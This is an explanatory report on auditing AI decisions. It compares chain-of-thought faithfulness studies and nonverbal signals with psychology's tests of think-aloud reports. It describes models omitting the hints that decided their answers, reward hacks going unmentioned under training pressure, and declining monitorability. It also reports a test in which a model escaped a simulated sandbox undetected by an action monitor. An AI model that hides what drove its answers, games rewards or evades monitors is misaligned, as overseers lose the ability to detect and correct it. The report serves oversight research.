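# Auditing AI decisions with written reasoning and nonverbal signals

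## What is a nonverbal signal, and why add one to the written reasoning?

Auditing an AI model's decision means finding out what led to it. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Auditors look first at this text, called the chain of thought or written reasoning. But even a long chain of thought can leave out something in the input that the model relied on. Researchers therefore also take measurements that do not depend on the wording.

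A hint test can reveal an omission in written reasoning. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and the model answers A. The researcher then repeats the question with a metadata tag added to the prompt that marks B as correct, and the model answers B. Its chain of thought contains several subject-matter reasons for B but no mention of the tag. Since nothing else in the prompt changed, the tag caused the new answer, unless the model's answers vary randomly between runs. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what caused the answer, so this reasoning is unfaithful even if its arguments for B are sound.

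Developers look for such cases in bulk with a text monitor, a second model that reads the written reasoning and judges whether something is wrong. In this case, the written reasoning contains almost no evidence of a problem. A nonverbal signal is any measure of how a model reached a decision that does not rely on the content of its text. The switch from A to B is a nonverbal signal because it shows the tag's influence regardless of what the model wrote.

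Monitors and signals usually produce a score, and researchers often compare them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random true case above a random false one. Suppose a detector rates five answers for suspicion. Two of them followed a hidden tag and score 0.9 and 0.4; the other three did not and score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false case, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when true cases are rare. If one answer in a thousand follows a hidden tag, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would normally have an AUROC of 0.9 or more, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be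 correct.

### Faithful, plausible and monitorable reasoning

Plausibility is how convincing a piece of reasoning looks to a reader, and it is a poor indicator of faithfulness. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes a medical question with a misleading hint that pointed to option D, that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral crusts on a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports option B. Its visible answer was D, with the explanation that diabetics pass more urine, which dilutes the minerals that form the crusts. That mechanism sounds reasonable but appears nowhere in the chain of thought.

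*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a definition of monitorability in which someone first specifies a property of the model's behaviour and then measures how accurately a monitor can predict it. The property may be an influence, such as what led the model to its answer, or a process, such as whether it applied a certain theorem. A hint test concerns influence. In the version that researchers used for *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the text monitor receives the chain of thought and some context about the task, but not the final answer.

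Written reasoning can be faithful without being monitorable, and the reverse. For example, a model might write that it noticed the tag and ignored it. If the tag actually decided the answer, the reasoning is unfaithful, but it still gives a text monitor the clue it needs. Reasoning can also be accurate at every step but omit the one factor a monitor needs, as Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* while reviewing earlier work.

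The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Nonverbal signals are part of that other evidence, so under this definition they can make a system more monitorable without making its text more faithful. This is the basic case for adding them.

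### How often the hint goes unmentioned

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are public. Each question came with one of six kinds of misleading hint, including a professor's opinion, a metadata tag and an answer key obtained without authorization. Of roughly 35,000 responses, 10,506 gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the chain of thought and the visible answer separately for words tied to the hint, such as "professor", "tagged" or "leaked".

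| Hint words in the chain of thought | Hint words in the visible answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In about two thirds of these cases, the visible answer shows no trace of the hint. Most of these can be caught by reading the chain of thought, which contains a hint word in 55.4% of all cases. The other 11.8% are harder to detect because neither the answer nor the chain of thought contains a hint word.

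Not all of the 55.4% is concealment. The most common pattern among the models with the highest rates was a long chain of thought followed by a one-letter answer, which leaves out everything, including the hint. Some cases look more deliberate. In one chain of thought, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it would not state that option D was false, "to avoid confusion". The rate also varied between models, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so a given model's rate may be far from the average.

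The kind of hint also mattered. Neither text contained a hint word in only 2.4% of cases where the hint was a professor's opinion, compared with about 38% where it was a visual pattern in the prompt, though there were just 186 cases of the latter. Cues that are hard to put into words may be less likely to be mentioned in writing.

The 11.8% depends on the word search, which can err either way. It misses paraphrases ("the person asking seems knowledgeable") and counts words like "source" and "consistent" that can turn up in ordinary working. A model can also mention a hint without acknowledging that it decided the answer. In *Lie to Me*, a companion study on the same set of questions, Young had other language models judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. When the hint was a professor's opinion, they found an acknowledgment in only 53.9% of cases. That leaves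 46.1% without an acknowledgment, compared with 2.4% without a mention in the word search. The 11.8% therefore probably understates the gap, but no firm figure can replace it, because Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart and agreed little more often than chance on the professor hints.

Young counted a response as influenced if it matched the hint's wrong answer, but a model might have chosen that answer anyway. The companion study looked at answers that the hint had changed and found 10,276 cases, so such coincidences are probably few.

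### Monitorability at the end of 2026

None of those 12 models is among the strongest of late 2026, and for the strongest models the trend is downward. A year earlier the outlook was fairly good. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reading the chain of thought caught more than watching actions alone, and that most leading models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". As late as March 2026, OpenAI published a paper with the reassuring title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

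Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that by September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) traced two relevant abilities through the stages of building a model at OpenAI. One is the ability to solve problems with no written reasoning, which matters because a model that does not need to write a step down can leave it out and still solve the problem. The other is controllability, the ability to shape the chain of thought on request.

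The first ability, reasoning without writing it down, grew as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lowering it is a main aim of early training. Some architecture changes also increased this ability. Controllability could rise with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, and with training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

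Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* supports this for controllability. Across 12 models, the relation between controllability and what a text monitor could detect depended on which control task and monitoring test the researchers chose. A model's skill at following instructions about its reasoning is therefore weak evidence about what it will leave out unprompted.

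AISI, which tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, gives the measurements. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

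Another AISI experiment told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result is evidence against monitoring actions alone, but it doesn't show how much reading the reasoning would have helped. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

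Training can also damage the chain of thought. Google tracked reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, in a training run where the training process could see the model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

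If the number of hacks grew in step with those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. Meanwhile, a text monitor that counted hacking words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run, Google removed the view of the reasoning and mentions stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The run in which mentions fell was small and not part of any production model, and even at its end the model still mentioned most of its hacks.

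Keeping the reasoning out of the grading may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several suspected causes of lost monitorability. One is that the reasoning accidentally leaks into the grading. Another is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so pressure on the answer can change the reasoning too.

### Three families of signal

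Attention signals use attention weight, the share of a model's internal lookup that goes to a given word or image patch. They might show heavy lookup of the tag while the model writes about something else. Confidence signals track how settled an answer is before the reasoning ends. Researchers measure this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the model's internal activations, or with a forced answer, which the model must give at once when its reasoning is cut short. Input ablation removes, blurs or replaces part of the input to see whether the answer changes.

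The hint test is a simple ablation that works because the researcher planted the tag and knows to remove it. In ordinary use, nobody knows which passage to remove, and testing every passage of a long prompt in turn would take many runs. An attention map might narrow the search. A probe might detect that the model had settled on an answer before it wrote any reasons, but that alone would not identify the tag as the cause.

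## How do psychologists check think-aloud reports against other measures?

A think-aloud report is what a person says when a researcher asks them to voice their thoughts during a task. Like an AI's written reasoning, it contains much more about how the decision was made than the final choice does, but it can be unreliable. The person may leave out something important, mention a thought they never had, or work differently because they are talking. To check whether talking changes how people work, psychologists compare people who talk with people who work in silence. To check what a person says, they compare it with a record of where that person looked or which information they opened.

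### What people can put into words

For much of the 20th century, behaviourist psychologists accepted think-aloud reports at most as a source of ideas to test by other means. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that researchers should treat them as measurements. This requires a theory of how people produce the reports, just as weighing something requires at least a rough theory of the pan balance. Their theory centres on short-term memory, which holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to at a given moment. People can voice what is in short-term memory but can only infer anything that never entered it.

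Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head holds several numbers along the way, including a carried 3 and the intermediate product 315, and can say each of them aloud. Adding 3 and 4 leaves no working to report, because the person retrieves the 7 from long-term memory in one step. With practice, other tasks become more like the addition. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run faster but hides its intermediate results. An expert may therefore have less to report than a beginner.

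The effect of thinking aloud also depends on what people must do to put their thoughts into speech. Saying a thought aloud should not change the thinking or its speed if the thought is already in words. Putting an image into words takes time but should not change the course of the thinking. Asking people to give reasons, or to report only certain kinds of thought, makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they do the task. The standard instruction in Ericsson and Simon's book on the method, *Protocol analysis* (1993), is therefore to say aloud whatever one would say silently to oneself, as if alone in the room.

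Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solved a puzzle by first aiming for an intermediate goal, X. A "yes" to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is weak evidence, because the person could say yes without remembering anything. Naming X in answer to an open question is stronger evidence, and mentioning X unprompted while still working on the puzzle is stronger still.

Even a good report leaves things out. Some information never enters short-term memory, some is there while the person is too busy to mention it, and some fades before the researcher asks. Ericsson and Simon cite a rule from the psychologist Karl Duncker that a report is fairly reliable only about what it contains. So if a person never mentions a factor, that is not good evidence that it played no part.

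### Reasons that people work out afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. Someone asked to explain a choice looks for a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, and reports that. The explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

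In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. As in a hint test, the researchers could show an influence that people's explanations left out.

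Forgetting could explain such failures, but another of their studies makes this less likely. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then asked them to name, among other things, a detergent. Eight such cues raised the average rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the word pairs, so they remembered the cue but missed its connection with their answer. When the researchers asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably affected them. But depending on the word, the number who claimed an influence ranged from 0% to 244% of the number who had probably been influenced.

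People can also credit the wrong cause. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Slightly fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

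The most direct evidence that people infer their reasons comes from an experiment that would now be called an input ablation. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. Removing it made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. When the other students were then shown the description, they predicted almost the same effect. Readers' accounts of their own reactions were about as accurate as the guesses of students who had read the extract without the description, and wrong in the same direction.

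Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They add that the results do not rule out accurate reports under better conditions, such as when a researcher interrupts people while they are thinking.

### A dispute over the questions

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of these findings but thought the questions had been unsuitable. Participants could answer many of the questions without consulting memory. If a researcher says "you took more shock than average" and asks why, the participant can simply guess. Other questions were about things participants could never have had in memory, such as how they would have felt about a text with a passage missing. Most of the studies also left enough time between the task and the question for participants to lose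 what had been in short-term memory.

They also re-examined Maier's experiment. Participants who described reaching the pendulum solution in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step reported it. This fits a model in which a thought that leads immediately to the next one is gone before the person can report it.

The reply works well for the missing-crib experiment, since a reader has no memory of reading the other version. It works less well for the stockings experiment. The interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people announced a choice, so delay can hardly explain why nobody mentioned position. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, the more likely explanation is that the shoppers never attended to position as a reason. But they concede that the earlier experiments contain little data on what people attended to, and that they can only speculate about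 it. Explaining each failed report by a lack of attention requires independent evidence of what the person was attending to. Eye movements and search records provide some of that evidence.

Both sides agree that an influence that works without a person's attention will be missing from even an honest report, and this matters for auditing.

### Testing reactivity

Asking people to report their thinking can change how they think, an effect called reactivity. To test for it, researchers randomly assign people to think aloud or work silently on the same problems. They compare how many problems each group solves and how long it takes. Where they can, they also compare which moves people make or which information they open, and in what order. Two groups can reach the same score by different methods, so equal accuracy alone does not rule out reactivity.

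Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, regard the extra time that thinking aloud takes as mostly harmless. A change in accuracy is more serious because it suggests people thinking aloud are no longer doing the task in the same way.

The early evidence fitted Ericsson and Simon's model fairly well. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, people worked out which feature of a pair of printed letters, such as size or colour, decided the right answer. The 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who did not, but took about 50% longer. On two formal logic problems, Newell and Simon compared the attempted proofs of seven people who thought aloud with those of 64 students who worked silently. Both groups tried essentially the same steps, including the same dead ends, about equally often.

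Asking for reasons, by contrast, improved performance in Gagné and Smith's study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. People who had to state a reason for each move needed fewer moves, and later did better on a harder version. Their reports were therefore a poor guide to how people solve the puzzle when nobody asks for reasons.

One objection is that all speech develops thought, whether or not the speaker gives reasons. Smagorinsky called putting thoughts into speech a process by which thinking reaches "a new level of articulation". Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, responded by separating thinking aloud from describing and explaining. If Smagorinsky is right about plain thinking aloud, people who think aloud should differ from silent controls even when nobody asks them to explain.

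Russo and colleagues tested this on four tasks. For two of them, the model predicts no change in accuracy. Accuracy could change on the other two, mental addition because it fills short-term memory and picture puzzles because people have to turn images into words. All 24 participants did all four tasks, with a different reporting condition for each task.

| Task | Expected effect of thinking aloud on accuracy | Observed effect |
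|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | None | No significant change |
| Choosing the better of two gambles | None | Up 20 percentage points |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | Possible change | Down 14 percentage points |
| Picture puzzles (Raven's matrices) | Possible change | No significant change |

The model predicted the results well for the anagrams and the addition. It did not predict the effect on the gambles, and the risk it predicted for the picture puzzles did not appear in the accuracy results. Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers should check each task by experiment instead of relying on theory. Each combination of task and condition had only six people, so the sizes of the two changes are uncertain.

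A much larger body of evidence favours thinking aloud. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis that Ericsson co-wrote, combines 94 comparisons covering nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, and remained so after controlling for whether the task was mainly visual. Describing or explaining one's thoughts, by contrast, raised performance. All kinds of reporting tended to make tasks take longer.

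Thinking aloud can raise accuracy on some tasks and lower it on others, even when its average effect is near zero. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, it improved accuracy on gambles and reduced it on addition. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the average over the four tasks showed no significant difference. The meta-analysis is good evidence that thinking aloud does not generally harm performance, but a researcher with a new task still needs a comparison group that works silently.

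Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, compared thinking aloud with silent play in what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to stay silent while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. On the same problems, talkers succeeded in 49% of trials and silent players in 53%. If talking made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time (p = 0.067), which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Talkers also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds compared with 117.7, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

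Wurgaft and colleagues' study was also large enough to compare success rates on individual problems. If talking led people to use a different method, some problems should have become relatively easier and others harder. The success rates correlated at 0.79 between talkers and silent players and at 0.83 between random halves of the talkers, a difference that was not significant. Thinking aloud may have lowered accuracy slightly, but there was no sign that it changed which problems people found hard.

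Psychologists can look more closely at how people reach a judgement by recording their search for information. A computer shows each piece of information only when the person asks for it, and logs every request. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* (1993) reports that thinking aloud made people slower but did not affect how much information they acquired, their pattern of acquiring it, or the accuracy of their judgements. These results are stronger evidence than equal accuracy alone that thinking aloud did not change how people reached their judgements.

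Eye tracking can change how people do a task too. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* (2025) describes 36 Chinese university students who filled gaps in English texts under one of three conditions. Of the 17 whose eyes the researchers tracked, 13 reported some negative effect, usually a mild one. One student was aware of the tracker and tried not to stay too long on any word or look away from the screen to think. In the think-aloud group, eight of the nine students reported a negative effect.

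These figures depend on people's own judgement of what affected them, which Nisbett and Wilson found can be wrong. In one of their experiments, students watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room. Afterwards, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but the ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet. The tracked students' comments show how a tracker might change reading, but establishing that it does would require a comparison with untracked readers.

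### Testing veridicality

Veridicality is how accurately and completely a report describes the person's thinking. Russo and colleagues divide failures into omissions, when people leave out thoughts they had, and commissions, when they report thoughts they did not have. No perfect record of a person's thinking exists, so researchers compare the report with a partial one, such as eye movements or a log of requests for information.

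Suppose a person is choosing a flat on a screen that keeps each flat's rent, size and travel time covered until clicked. They say, "B is cheaper than C." Before looking at the log of clicks, the researcher writes down that this statement implies the person opened the rents of both B and C. The researcher then aligns the log with the speech recording and searches for those clicks in a window that starts a few seconds before the statement. The window starts early because speech lags behind looking. People move their eyes two to four times a second but speak only two or three words in that time.

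The last step is to count matches, omissions and contradictions. Suppose the person opened 12 boxes and talked about the contents of eight, seven of which they had opened. That gives seven matches, five omissions and one contradiction, the remark about the unopened box, which may be an invention or a guess. The report covers 7 of the 12 opened boxes (58%), and 7 of the 8 boxes it mentions (88%) were opened. Researchers need both figures because a report can be accurate but incomplete.

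Psychologists also need a baseline for how often remarks would match the log by chance. If the person opened nearly every box, almost any remark would match. One way to estimate the baseline is to pair the same remarks with a different stretch of the log and see how far the match rate falls.

The simplest tests compare what people say they will do with what they do next. Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed a mismatch between behaviour and speech during a task. In that study, Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people sorted about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48% of trials. They seemed to be following a rule they could not put into words.

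Dulany and O'Connell (1963) showed that guessing could explain why people sorted 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated the rule on only 48% of trials. Someone who guesses will put half the cards in the right pile, so people who know the rule on a share *k* of trials and guess on the others will sort *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of the cards correctly. That equals 0.718 when *k* is 0.436, which is close to 48%. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

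This is very strong evidence that the stated rules matched the behaviour. But the task was to find a rule and apply it, so little besides the rule could affect what people did. Everyday choices have many possible influences, and a person's stated reason may fit a choice without having decided it.

Search records show what people leave out of think-aloud reports. In *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research*, some participants thought aloud while a computer logged their requests for information. The log captured what they looked up more completely than their speech did. The paper recommends the log for studying what information people acquire, and speech for studying how they use it or what they recall from long-term memory. However, people who used the computer while thinking aloud tended to voice fewer evaluations, though practice with the system beforehand may prevent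 this.

Studies of websites also find that people go quiet at informative moments. In a small study from 2010, Cooke found that at least 77% of users' remarks concerned things an eye tracker could easily show, which suggested that speech added little. Other researchers repeated the study with 60 people from more varied backgrounds and heard many more doubts, judgements about the site and expressions of frustration, none of which an eye tracker can record directly. Silences made up 27% of the record. During them, people mostly scanned pages for information, and their eye movements revealed some of the obstacles they met.

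In reading research, verbal reports cover more strategies than eye tracking does. In *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, three expert researchers went through a list of 47 reading strategies and agreed that eye tracking could confidently identify 13, mostly forms of skimming and scanning. Eye tracking could not reliably identify when readers made a prediction, used background knowledge or had a reason for an answer. The figure of 13 is the experts' judgement, not a measured detection rate. The list came from verbal reports, so it probably favours strategies that people can talk about.

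In the gap-filling task, readers had to complete the phrase "celebrating the _____ festivals" from a bank of words, and 35 of the 36 correctly chose "traditional". One strong student's eye movements suggested that she first expected a noun after "the", then saw "festivals" and began looking for an adjective. Only her spoken report afterwards made clear that she had relied mainly on the two neighbouring words. A weaker student, who thought aloud, reached the same answer quickly. He didn't mention his rapid search through the word bank, but his speech revealed that he had mistaken "lamb" for "lame". Because the two records came from different people, they show what each method can pick up but can't show how often the methods agree.

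In *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets*, Benz, Taha and Vorholzer (2026) recorded the speech and gaze of 20 physics students. The students looked at graphs from an experiment in which a motor pulled an object across a rough surface. They decided whether the object was sticking, sliding or doing both, and wrote a justification. Each student judged one dataset while thinking aloud and another in silence, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze both times.

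Thinking aloud made no significant difference to what the students wrote (p = 0.805) or where they looked (p = 0.713). A p-value of 0.805 means that, if thinking aloud had no effect, differences at least as large as those observed would appear about 80% of the time. It does not mean there is an 80% chance of no effect. With so few students, the study could miss a sizeable effect. If thinking aloud raised the share of students who mentioned some feature of the graph from 50% to 80%, an ordinary test on two sets of 20 answers would miss the change about half the time. Benz and colleagues warn that the result does not show the conditions are equivalent. To show equivalence, they would need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

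They also compared how often students looked at, spoke about and wrote about data on force. These data accounted for 60.0% of the students' fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), 41.7% of the references in their speech and 38.0% of those in their written justifications. Benz and colleagues interpret this as selection in stages, in which people say only part of what they look at and write down even less.

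The drop from 60.0% to 41.7% probably overstates how much the students left out. Students who thought aloud also talked about measurement uncertainty, which has no location on the graph and so never appears among the fixations. This lowers every other topic's share of the speech, even if students mention everything they looked at. To measure omission directly, the researchers would have to check whether each student mentioned each item they fixated on.

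### What speech adds to behaviour

The comparisons so far use behaviour to check speech, but speech can also separate people whose behaviour looks the same. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, studied a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, if you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? Many people think "first", but the answer is second. Researchers usually take a correct answer as a sign that the person stopped to reflect, and the tempting answer as a sign that they did not.

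In the first of two studies, 47 people thought aloud and 52 others worked silently as a control group. There was no detectable difference in their scores. Judging by what people said, 19.8% of correct answers involved no reflection, while 28.5% of the tempting wrong answers came after some. The usual scoring, which treats correct answers as reflective and tempting wrong ones as unreflective, was therefore right most of the time but wrong in a substantial minority of cases.

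The first figure may be too high, because Byrd and colleagues counted an answer as reflective only if the speaker reconsidered it aloud or voiced a reason for or against it. Someone who hesitated silently and then said "second" would count as unreflective. By Duncker's rule, the second figure is safer, because it is based on what people did say. The raters agreed only moderately on which answers were reflective.

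Until recently, such coding took so much work that most think-aloud studies were small. Wurgaft and colleagues used a speech recognition model to transcribe recordings of people playing the Game of 24. A language model then turned each transcript into a search graph, in which each node is a set of available numbers and each link is an arithmetic step. Two of the researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 trials by hand. At that rate, all 4,947 trials would have taken about 816 hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in under two hours for $74.

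The model's graphs matched the human coders' graphs less closely than the coders' graphs matched each other, though there was a lot of overlap. A bigger problem was that many people said little, even though the software prompted quiet participants to speak. The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 original trials because the recording contained nothing relevant to the task. If people tend to fall silent when a problem is hard, as Ericsson and Simon suggest, the remaining trials may not be typical.

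The experiment also didn't include a separate record of the search. Players mentioned a subgoal, such as making 12 and then doubling it, in only 9% of trials. They may seldom set subgoals, or they may set them without saying so. A larger sample would make the 9% figure more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

Psychologists also test whether think-aloud reports help predict what people do. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* uses 44,038 transcripts, each paired with the choice the speaker made between risky options. Language models that analysed the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. The speech therefore carried information about the choices that behaviour alone did not provide. But this is a weaker test than checking whether the speech accurately reports the person's thinking. A person who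 has already decided may talk mostly about the advantages of the chosen option, and those remarks would predict the choice well even if something else had caused it.

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, asked whether speech could help identify the process behind a choice. Very different processes can lead to the same choices. One person might combine the sums and probabilities of each gamble into an overall value before comparing the gambles, while another follows a rule such as avoiding any chance of a large loss. A researcher who sees only a few choices may be unable to tell which process a person used.

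The researchers used data from 72 people who had each made 19 choices while thinking aloud. They gave a language model some of each person's choices, in one condition alone and in the other with the think-aloud transcripts, and had it propose possible decision processes as short computer programs. They then scored the programs on ten choices that the model had not seen. Adding the transcripts improved the best program's fit to these unseen choices for 59.7% of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). It also changed the class of the best program for 69.4% of people.

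The improvement in fit is the firmer result, although about four in ten people showed none. The change of class is harder to interpret because a language model can propose different programs each time it runs. Xie and colleagues do not report how often the class changed between two searches that both used choices alone, so some of the 69.4% may reflect this variation. Even a program that predicts well may not describe the process the person went through.

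### What gaze leaves open

Eye movements accurately show where someone looked, but not how they interpreted what they saw. A radiologist's gaze can rest on a lesion for some time without showing whether the radiologist recognised it. A student in the experiment by Benz and colleagues could look at the right part of the graph and misread a rising line as an object standing still. A reader who looks back and forth between two paragraphs several times might be comparing them, trying to summarise them, or confused.

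People also use things they do not look at directly, so an area without fixations may still have influenced a decision. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* describes a study by Williams and Davids in which football players watched filmed matches and judged where the final pass would go. Speech and gaze revealed about equally well which areas of the screen the players attended to. Speech missed some quick shifts of attention but picked up players' use of information outside their central vision, which the eye tracker did not record.

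A mismatch between speech and gaze can have several explanations. If someone looks at a price for five seconds and never mentions it, they may have weighed it silently, found it irrelevant or been thinking about something else. Gaze data is useful for finding possible omissions, and researchers can then ask the person about those specific moments. To find out whether the price affected the choice, they have to change the price and see whether the choice changes.

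Agreement between speech and gaze is not conclusive either. None of these studies planted a hidden influence and then measured whether speech and gaze together exposed it more often than speech alone. An eye tracker might well have shown Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers looking longest at the right-most stockings. They would have said those were the best quality, and the two records would have agreed. The study revealed the effect of position because the four pairs were identical, so quality could not explain the choice.

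## Do those checks carry over to a model's written reasoning?

The checks carry over in part. Researchers can compare a model's written reasoning with a second record, as psychologists compare speech with gaze, and they can run experiments on a model that would be impossible on a person. But written reasoning has a different function from a think-aloud report, and the second record is less independent of the reasoning than gaze is of speech.

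### Matching the measures

Each kind of nonverbal signal has a rough human counterpart. One counterpart to input ablation is the search record. Another is a regression on a judge's past decisions, which estimates how much weight the judge gave each piece of information.

| Human measure | Model measure | What the pairing keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Attention weights | A record of where information came from, step by step | Eyes rest on one spot at a time, while a model looks up many places at once. In later layers, the state at each place already mixes in information from elsewhere |
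| Confidence ratings | Probes | A number that researchers can compare with actual accuracy | People give ratings knowingly. A probe learns from labelled examples and may pick up something that merely goes along with confidence |
| Response time | The point at which the answer becomes fixed | An estimate of when the deciding ended | Response time needs no intervention. Forced answers interrupt the model, which may change its answer |
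| Search records, or regression on a judge's past decisions | Input ablation | Evidence about which information mattered | A log shows what someone opened, and a regression gives average weights over many cases. Ablation tests a single case, but the altered input may look unlike anything in training |

Ablation is the check that most clearly works better on models than on human participants. Nisbett and Wilson needed separate groups of students to test the effect of the messy crib, because a student who had read one version of the extract would remember it when reading the other. A model keeps no memory of an earlier run unless someone supplies it, so an auditor can give the same model both versions and repeat each one to see how much the answers vary by chance. The auditor can also rewrite the model's reasoning halfway through or overwrite its activations.

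Response time has the loosest counterpart in written reasoning. The closest substitute is the length of the reasoning, which can be a misleading measure of difficulty. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to find paths through complicated mazes. When given an open grid with no walls, which needs almost no search, the model often wrote extremely long traces and in many cases reached its length limit. Trace length matched difficulty only on problems like those in training.

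### Working memory as well as report

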